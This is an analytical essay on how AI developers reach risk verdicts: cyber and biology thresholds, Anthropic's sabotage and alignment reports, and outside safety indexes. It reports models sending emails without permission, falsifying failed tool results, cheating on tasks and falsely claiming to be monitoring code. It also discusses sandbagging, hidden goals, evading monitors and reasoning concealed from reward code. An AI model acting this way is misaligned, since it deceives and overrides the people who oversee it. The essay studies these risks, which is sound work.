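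The decision is easy to defend, because a needless High label blocks some legitimate requests, while a mistaken all-clear could contribute to mass casualties. But once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether the model has the capability. Anthropic acknowledges that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when its safeguards already cover the risk. It finds it hard to be confident whether any model passes CB-1, applies CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier, and has prioritised developing better CB-2 tests over repairing the CB-1 ones. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but it means the CB-1 label could remain a precaution for years, in which case it would do little to distinguish one model from another.

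### The cyber level from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity level began as a precaution and became a positive finding within seven months.

An earlier warning sign was the rise in scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was already planning as though each new model could reach High.

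On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. It applied the label because the model was the first to pass all three of its "canary thresholds", one for each of three skills:

- finding and exploiting flaws, tested with professional capture-the-flag challenges
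- consistency, tested with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications
- running an attack from start to finish, tested on simulated networks that OpenAI calls Cyber Range

The tests for the first two skills count success differently. A capture-the-flag challenge counts as solved if any of 12 attempts works, whereas CVE-Bench scores single attempts. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt would score nearly 99% on the first measure and 30% on the second.

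OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient. The challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders. Irregular, an outside security firm, reached a compatible result. Its *Model Evaluation* found strong performance on individual tasks, but the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which requires longer planning. Irregular described High as "a conservative deployment posture".

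That qualification was easy to miss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which sounds like a finding (Fortune, 2026). The same article quoted the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence.

The label also changed on a small difference in at least one score. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, had not been consistent enough for High. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102. If the attempts were independent, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. The two models also did equally well on capture-the-flag. OpenAI weighed Cyber Range and other evidence as well, so the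 label may not have depended on CVE-Bench alone, but the change of label does not by itself show a large gain in ability.

OpenAI then extended High safeguards to general-purpose models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as it noted when it released that model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. This was another precautionary judgement, this time at Critical rather than High. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

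By 1 September the claim had changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold, which requires either of the two capabilities in the table. The company gave three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
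- It therefore built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, along the way, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In trials led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it used several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

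This is much stronger evidence than passing a canary test, because Astra did some of the things that the definition describes. But the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's two expert-led examples come from one browser and one operating system. The examples don't directly show that Astra meets the whole definition, though it is fair to infer this because the targets are very hard.

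OpenAI released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The evidence for the Critical level came from a version with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. Like the Zero Energy result, the level therefore describes the model rather than what an ordinary subscriber can get it to do.

### Any test or all tests

OpenAI treated a model as High for cyber risk only if it passed all three canary tests, but either of two capabilities is enough for Critical. Whether a rule requires all of its criteria or only one has a large effect on how often a developer rates a model too high or too low.

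Suppose that a developer has ten tests. Each gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack the capability, and each detects 80% of models that have it. If the tests are independent, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

and the chance that a dangerous model sets off all ten is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

Assigning the higher risk level when any one of the ten tests is positive wrongly flags 40% of harmless models, while requiring all ten to be positive misses 89% of dangerous ones. Requiring at least five positives seems to solve the problem, since it flags 0.006% of harmless models and detects 99.4% of dangerous ones.

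That result is unrealistically good, because tests of a single model are rarely independent. Poor tools or frequent refusals would lower all its scores at once, and several tests may draw on the same skill. The next table compares three cases: ten independent tests, two independent groups of five tests that always agree within each group, and ten tests that always agree.

| Rule | Ten independent tests | Two groups of five | All ten agree |
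|---|---|---|---|
| Any test: false alarms | 40% | 9.8% | 5% |
| Any test: detection | almost 100% | 96% | 80% |
| At least five: false alarms | 0.006% | 9.8% | 5% |
| At least five: detection | 99.4% | 96% | 80% |
| All tests: false alarms | almost 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| All tests: detection | 11% | 64% | 80% |

If the tests always agree, the any-test and all-test rules give the same result, and ten tests provide no more information than one. Dependence between tests makes the any-test rule raise fewer false alarms and the all-test rule miss fewer dangerous models, but it also removes most of the advantage of many tests. A developer should therefore find out how often its tests fail together before choosing a rule.

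The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common the capability is. If one model in ten has it and the tests are independent, only about 22% of the models that the any-test rule flags are dangerous. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to closer testing, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model is dangerous.

This arithmetic also applies to OpenAI's canary tests. An all-test rule is lenient when failing a single test is enough to clear a model. If three independent tests each caught 80% of dangerous models, 49% of dangerous models would fail at least one and be cleared. If each caught 95%, 14% would still be cleared. Canary thresholds therefore have to be low enough that a dangerous model almost never scores below one.

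OpenAI requires all three skills because every severely harmful past cyberattack it analysed had needed all three. The weakness in this reasoning is that people carried out those attacks. A criminal group that already has consistent, patient operators might need a model only to find useful flaws and write the code that exploits them, and a model that automates those two jobs would meet the written definition of High. A rule that mechanically required all three skills would miss such cases, but OpenAI can allow for them because its advisory group also considers other evidence.

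### How far from the line, and on which test

A risk level replaces the distances between a model's scores and their thresholds with a single position on a scale. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview on several tests related to known biological weapons. The scores on three of these tests, and the thresholds above which Anthropic considers a result notable, were as follows.

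| Test | Line | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (average expert) | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The two models fall on different sides of the threshold on the first task, although their scores are only 0.04 apart. Both are above the threshold on the image questions, with more than twice the average expert's score. A rule that flags a model for exceeding the threshold on any test would flag Opus 4.8, but a rule that requires exceeding it on every test would not. Anthropic didn't use either rule. It judged the results to be consistent with significant help to people with basic training, and applied its safeguards.

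A single test can also give conflicting results on whether a model matches experts. Anthropic gave its models a problem in designing RNA sequences, which 57 human specialists had attempted since 2018. Opus 4.8 did better than the 90th-percentile specialist, and better than every other model tested, at predicting how well sequences would work. But it scored below the 75th percentile at designing new ones.

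Saturation, when models score at or near the top of a test, also hides how far a model is from a threshold. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so those tests no longer measure how far a model is from replacing a researcher, and Anthropic has stopped reporting them. For Opus 4.8, it relied partly on mistakes that staff had noticed in about 5,600 working sessions. In one, the model kept telling a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running. Such mistakes are good evidence that the model can't replace senior researchers. Anthropic points out that they don't rule out the model greatly accelerating research, so the company also follows the trend in its capability index.

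### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, by comparing it with Mythos Preview. It had tested Mythos Preview with its full set of methods, including expert trials, and judged that the model fell short of the threshold. Opus 4.8 seemed no more capable, so Anthropic ran only automated tests on it and applied the same conclusion. The argument works if Opus 4.8 is no stronger than Mythos Preview at anything that matters for the threshold.

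Opus 4.8 was stronger than Mythos Preview on two tests. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's zero mainly to a grading program that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach, and adds that it doesn't use this test to decide on thresholds. That explanation may well be right, but it means the result can't be used as evidence in either direction.

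The other was the prediction half of the RNA exercise, where Opus 4.8's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.786 with the truth and Mythos Preview's had 0.768. Anthropic responded with a measure that earlier cards had not included, the correlation among only the 5% of sequences that a model ranks highest. On this measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The new measure makes sense because a laboratory would make only the most promising candidates, and Opus 4.8's lead on the original measure was tiny. But a developer that chooses a measure after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to discount an awkward result, and readers would have more reason to trust the new measure if Anthropic had named it beforehand.

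The rest of the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion. On nine general tests in the life sciences, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview once, tied once and did worse seven times. The conclusion looks reasonable, though a full set of trials on Opus 4.8 would have made it more secure.

A second objection concerns the threshold itself, which Anthropic had rewritten since its previous two cards.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
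|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much help | Significant | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording clearly requires a model to provide more help, so a model that doesn't reach the new threshold could still have crossed the old one. The change didn't simply raise the threshold, because the new version also covers less destructive weapons, and a model could cross it without crossing the old one.

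The most important case is a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing any of them. Such a model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up experts, but it has a partial answer. It judged Mythos Preview under the old wording, so if Opus 4.8 really is no more capable, that judgement covers Opus 4.8 under both versions of the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends more on the comparison between the two models than on the new definition.

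### When a category disappears

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework changed more than the wording of a threshold. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, meaning its power to change people's beliefs, and "low" in the three other categories. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so GPT-4o was rated "medium" overall because of persuasion alone.

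In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying that they had played no practical part in its process. It also stopped rating persuasion, because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A model with the same abilities as GPT-4o would now get no persuasion level, and someone comparing the 2024 rating with a later system card might wrongly conclude that the risk had disappeared.

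"High" is now the lower of the two remaining levels, although its name suggests the upper part of a scale. It covers everything from a model that just passes the canary tests to one just short of Critical. Models below High get no level, and OpenAI doesn't assign levels for dangers it doesn't formally track. It only tracks capabilities it can measure, so risks that are hard to measure, such as a model's ability to carry out a long attack without direction, remain under study without a level.

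### Fixed numbers or judgement

Outsiders could check risk levels if every level followed automatically from published numbers, but developers have good reasons to keep some discretion. A perfect score on ExploitBench might have come from leaked answers, and a faulty grading program may have given Mythos Preview a zero. Under an automatic rule, errors like these would determine the level. OpenAI wants its advisory group to be able to consider how sound a test is, and a precautionary label such as the one for GPT-5.3-Codex also requires discretion.

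Critics answer that it is hard to hold a developer to a threshold without a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in *AI Lab Watch*, a newsletter on developers' safety practices, welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but calls it "underspecified". It says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The company also gains from releasing the model it is judging. Without a clear threshold fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it would have judged a rival's model the same way.

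A number helps only if it measures the right thing, as a recent OpenAI proposal illustrates. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on *perplexity* and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

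Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to calculate, but it is only distantly related to any threat scenario. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become far better at finding software flaws while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

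A more promising approach is to keep the judgement but make any departure from the numbers visible. Before testing, the developer publishes each test, its measure and its threshold. Afterwards, it publishes the scores and explains any decision that goes against them. OpenAI already does part of this. On one biology test, its indicative threshold is 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. If Anthropic had announced its top-5% measure before running the RNA exercise, its case for discounting Opus 4.8's lead would have been much harder to dispute.

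## Reaching an overall verdict from mixed evidence

A threshold gives a developer a written standard for judging a model, even if senior staff decide whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic sets no threshold for the risk that a model does serious harm of its own accord. Its staff gather audit scores, impressions from daily use and facts about the company's security, then choose a phrase such as "very low" to describe the risk. Panels of outside experts work in a similar way when they grade AI companies.

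### The evidence behind an alignment verdict

Anthropic's broadest test is its automated behavioural audit. An AI auditor writes a user's messages and the outputs of tools, trying to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. A model then scores each session from 1 to 10 on a range of traits. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of customers in April 2026, according to *Section 4a*, a page of third-party notes on the system card. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on essentially every measure.

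These scores are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios but, like a benchmark's failure rate, they don't give a probability of harm.

Anthropic fills some of the gaps in its tests by having staff use a new model for their own work before release and report anything odd. With Mythos Preview, this use rather than the tests revealed the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot. Anthropic also reviews training tasks for rewards that might encourage bad behaviour. It had an earlier Claude model rate how strongly each training environment for Claude Opus 4.6 encouraged power-seeking, and none scored above 18 out of 100.

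Monitoring continues after the model is in use. For more than 90% of employees, another Claude model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Opus 4.6 produced. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarised.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 sets out the steps from evidence to verdict unusually clearly. It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Deliberate misuse by people is out of scope. The verdict that the risk is "very low but not negligible" depends on four claims.

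| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained this way are unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals | Earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use | Holds only for models similar to their predecessors |
| 2. The assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6 | Audit, pilot use, study of the model's internal workings | Tests can't cover every situation |
| 3. Opus 4.6 could not have hidden them | Careless errors; at most 18% success at secret side tasks | Another test of covert ability gave unusable results |
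| 4. It can't plan or reason secretly well enough to get past the safeguards | None of 16 staff thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Staff opinion, because the model had outgrown most automated tests |

The first three claims together support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 very probably has no *coherent* misaligned goals, meaning goals it pursues across many different situations. Anthropic admits it has a weaker case for ruling out bad behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. For that, it relies more on the fourth claim and on monitoring and security.

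Some findings under the second claim were not reassuring. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission and falsified the results of tools that had failed. In some tests where it operated a computer through the screen, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic interprets the pattern as over-eagerness to finish assigned tasks. None of the incidents seemed to involve an attempt to deceive a monitor that could read the model's reasoning, which supports that interpretation. But concluding "no dangerous goals" from these findings still takes judgement, and a stricter reviewer could accept all of them and reach a harsher verdict.

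### Which premises carry the conclusion

Anthropic considers its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings "load-bearing" for most routes to harm, so a large change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. Basic probability theory shows how the first three depend on one another.

Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a model has dangerous hidden goals. Let d be the probability that the assessment would detect such goals if they existed. If a model without them always passes, the probability that a model has them despite passing is

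p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Anthropic gives no value for either quantity. With p at 5%, purely as an illustration, the results are:

| Chance of detection (d) | Remaining probability of hidden goals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

If the model could always fool the assessment, a clean result would not change the probability. The second claim is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the third is true, and the third is harder to test.

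Anthropic's best evidence on detection comes from exercises with models that its researchers deliberately made misbehave. In one, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted quirks without human help. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteur models and cleared both harmless ones. These are good results, but the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and researchers tried hard to hide the bad trait in only one major exercise.

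One of the three quirks the auditor missed was a passive form of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, on research tasks, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill. Missing it matters a good deal for the verdict because sandbagging on safety research is one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers.

Anthropic rates the mitigating factors for each route as strong, moderate or weak, and in its summary it never rates monitoring above moderate. The only strong factor against widespread sandbagging on safety research is the model's apparent lack of inclination to do it, and all the others are weak. The case against this route therefore depends almost entirely on the first three claims, and the auditor had already overlooked a planted example of the behaviour.

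Anthropic doesn't explain how it combined eight sets of ratings into one phrase. Suppose each route had a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%. If all eight depended on the same hidden flaw, that chance could be close to 0.5%. Readers can't tell which figure is closer to Anthropic's view, or whether Anthropic calculated a total.

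The supporting evidence overlaps too. The secret side tasks support both the third and fourth claims. Opus 4.5's good record in use supports the first claim and is also one reason Anthropic trusts the model to help audit its successor. If Opus 4.5 had an undiscovered flaw, several parts of the argument would weaken together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that badly aggregating even correct research can produce an overconfident safety assessment. The paper is about alignment research done by AI agents, but people can make the same mistake.

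One part of the Opus 4.6 report deserves imitation. Anthropic lists findings that would call the verdict into doubt, including:

- a success rate above 60% on the secret side tasks
- wide use of a newly trained model without a fresh audit
- use of a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does

This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The list gives conditions for reopening the argument, but not the word that should replace "very low".

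### Why the best-aligned model can carry the most risk

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Both judgements can be true because how well aligned a model is and how much risk it poses are different things.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates two conditions for the model it covers to cause harm: the model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. Alignment affects how often the model tries, while capability, monitoring and security affect how often it succeeds.

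In an invented example, an older model attempts something harmful in 10 of every million tasks, and 1% of those attempts get past the safeguards, so it succeeds 0.1 times per million tasks. A newer model makes only 4 attempts per million tasks, but 5% of them succeed, so it succeeds 0.2 times. The newer model is better aligned but twice as dangerous per task. If staff trust it with three times as many tasks, it causes six times as much harm in total, and more if each success does more damage.

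The real evidence is also mixed. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave models computer tasks and told them not to cheat. Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time. But Mythos Preview was somewhat better at keeping secrets. In the side-task test, its rate of undetected success in sessions with long written reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%, which is still low.

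Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less, so its failures may be rarer but more serious. Anthropic's card illustrates this with a mountain guide, who may lead clients into more danger than a novice would because clients hire the guide for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their mountain, whereas the public is more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. The objection is fair about who bears the risk, but it doesn't change how the frequency and severity of failures combine into overall risk.

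Anthropic's reasons for the "very low" judgement had also changed since Opus 4.6. It now thought the model might be able to do everything the routes to harm required, if nobody monitored it and it could keep retrying. Anthropic could no longer rely on general limits to the model's skill, only on limits to how secretly and reliably it could act. Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than usual. Better audit results and better monitoring had to make up for this.

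Reading only "best-aligned" might lead someone to give Mythos Preview more access and less supervision, which would increase the risk that the other statement describes. Someone who read only "greatest risk" might keep using an older model that cheats more often. Both readers would miss the card's different results for other dangers. For example, according to *Overview*, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons.

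Both readers would also miss Anthropic's account of its own mistakes. The company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and accepted that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* highlighted this admission. When Anthropic first used the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed.

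One of the errors also affects the earlier verdict on Opus 4.6. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, the code that calculated the reward could see the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, which monitors rely on. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error made a significant difference to Mythos Preview. The same error had occurred in the training of Opus 4.6, yet Anthropic had supported the third claim in its Opus 4.6 report partly by saying that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged any particular kind of reasoning. Readers of that report could not tell from the phrase "very low but not negligible" that some of the evidence behind it had weakened.

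### What outside reviewers dispute

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, challenged the inference that a model with a clean assessment has no hidden goals. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk, partly because its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in this. Redwood Research argues that neither tests of covert ability nor exercises with planted flaws strongly support such a claim.

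According to the critique, training tends to remove bad goals that show, so a model that still has such goals after training is likely to be better than average at hiding them. In the formula above, d should therefore be the chance of catching such a model, which tests on ordinary models may overestimate.

The "very low" verdict could still be right. The post also discusses the view that models at this level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessments show. If p, the probability before the audit, is only 0.1%, it will still be 0.1% after a useless audit. But the verdict would then rest on a prior belief, and thousands of audit sessions would have added little support for it.

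Agreement among evaluators may be weaker evidence than it appears. Redwood Research points out that METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* relies on claims similar to Anthropic's about how reliable assessments are. If these claims are wrong, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong for the same reason.

Direct testing by outsiders gives some separate reassurance. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, although all the models it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to. User reports are less reassuring. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher had not seen the models tell clear, deliberate lies, but found their outputs on very hard tasks quite often extremely misleading. This impression isn't backed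 by a count, but it is still relevant because an audit made up of easier tasks could miss the problem.

The same dispute arises with other developers. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm through loss of control. In November, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research replied that the company's safety reports don't demonstrate low risk. Their criticism concerns the company's evidence, and the risk could still be low.

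### What "very low" commits a developer to

Anthropic's wording changed several times during 2026.

| Model | Verdict on misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

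Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the move to "low" in August followed cybersecurity incidents. The risk report that announced the move also covered a model that the public can't use. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the internal Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

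These phrases do commit Anthropic to something. "Not negligible" rules out treating the risk as zero. "Higher than for previous models" ranks the risk above that of earlier models, and the change from "very low" to "low" means that the company's estimate has risen. But readers cannot tell from these phrases how large the increase is. If the risk began at 1 in 10,000 and doubled with each release, it would pass 1% at the seventh doubling. Anthropic could truthfully have written "very low, but higher than before" each time, because it has never said where "very low" ends.

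Anthropic does give one number, in a footnote about severity. The threats it prioritises include those that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, for example from 2% to 3% or more. Anthropic doesn't say in the footnote how likely Mythos Preview is to bring this about.

The scope of the verdict also changed between reports. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered use by governments and other AI developers as well as its own use, and included honest mistakes with grave consequences. For Mythos Preview, it left out honest mistakes and routes that depend on outside use, because few outsiders had access. The verdict "higher than for previous models" therefore compares two assessments that didn't cover quite the same risks.

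The wording around a headline verdict can change while the verdict stays the same. On 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it had to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it believed it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later, it limited the claim about an achievable path to the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The revised claim is much weaker because it doesn't cover failures that future models might introduce. The verdict remained "very low, but higher than for previous models".

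Anthropic could attach a rough range to each phrase, for example by defining "very low" as below 0.1%. Two reviewers who both accept "very low" could then at least find out whether they disagree by a factor of a hundred. The number would be a guess and would look more scientific than it is, but the phrase is based on the same guesswork.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) bases its headline grades on the judgements of seven outside experts. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades companies rather than models. The experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey. The evidence ran up to 3 June 2026.

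The experts gave each company a letter grade in each area they covered, with no prescribed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0. It then averaged the experts' grades within each area and averaged the six area scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
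|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic's overall grade of C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The D+ was the joint highest grade in that area. One reviewer called the company's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

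Because the overall grade is an average, good marks for openness and governance make up for the poor mark on existential safety. Anthropic's published letter grades in the other five areas average 2.8, a B−. If existential safety counted for half the total, the company would get about 2.05, a C. If the overall grade were the lowest area grade, it would get a D+. The experts could choose their own weights within an area, but the institute weighted the areas equally.

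The letter grades also exaggerate some small differences. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) although its score of 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7), so the institute evidently rounds down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The index's summary table shows OpenAI falling to a C from a C+ six months earlier, but the text of the results still gives it a C+. Even if all seven experts had graded every area, one expert raising OpenAI's grade by a letter in one area would have added about 0.024 to its overall score, roughly enough to change the overall grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

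Reviewers could decide how to weight the evidence, which let them mark companies down for lawsuits over deaths and self-harm even where the companies' models did well on benchmarks. This discretion also led to uneven treatment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

A low grade may also reflect missing information. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and Mistral, which came last with 0.33, did not. Mistral's poor benchmark results are direct evidence of a problem, but an F for governance partly reflects how little there was to assess.

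### Composites inside the grade

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are themselves composite scores, so the experts saw averages before they applied any weights of their own.

| Benchmark suite | What it combines | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five tests | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| TrustLLM | Six dimensions, from truthfulness to privacy | 0.62 | 0.58 |
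| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Six benchmarks | 34.8 | 42.3 |

On the dashboard, where lower scores are better, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from one benchmark, on refusing dangerous questions about viruses, where Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 33.3 for Opus 4.7 and 33.9 for GPT-5.5. Experts concerned about biological weapons and those concerned mainly about honesty would both want to know this.

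Missing or faulty results can also affect the averages, where higher is worse. Alibaba's Qwen model has no result on the dashboard's test of resistance to attacks on AI agents, so its average of 56.3 covers only the other five benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored 90.9 on that test and averages 60.2. If Qwen had scored 90, its average would be about 61.9, slightly worse than DeepSeek's.

In HELM Safety, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average of 0.87 despite scoring 0.00 on a test of social bias. The published figure matches the average of the other four tests. Leaving out the zero may well be right, because that test requires an exact match with the expected answer and the model may have replied in the wrong format. But including it would lower the average to 0.70, below DeepSeek's 0.80. Somebody made that choice several steps before a panellist assigned a grade, and readers can't see it from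 Google DeepMind's grade of C.

### The same policies scored by formula

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, also rates companies rather than models, but its ratings are narrower and leave less to discretion. It scores a company's published safety framework, the policy for identifying and handling severe risks, on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's framework scores 34%.

The two schemes share much of their material. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's four headings (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) for its own grades on safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the scoring to the panel. The panel gave Anthropic a B−, which is 2.7 out of 4.3 on the institute's scale, or about 63%.

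A score of 34% on a detailed checklist and a letter grade of B− can both be right for the same policy, because the two scales have different zero points. A policy can satisfy a third of a demanding checklist and still strike an expert as fairly good. But readers would get very different ideas of the policy depending on which result a journalist reported.

The formula is easier to check, because readers can find the criteria on which Anthropic lost points and argue about them one at a time. With the B−, outsiders have only the experts' published comments and can't work out how much each criticism lowered the grade. But the panel can consider problems that a checklist might leave out. One reviewer thought that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by weakening its promise to pause development unilaterally. A formula could include that only if someone had already written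 a criterion for it and assigned it points.

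## Rare failures, weak safeguards and untested conditions

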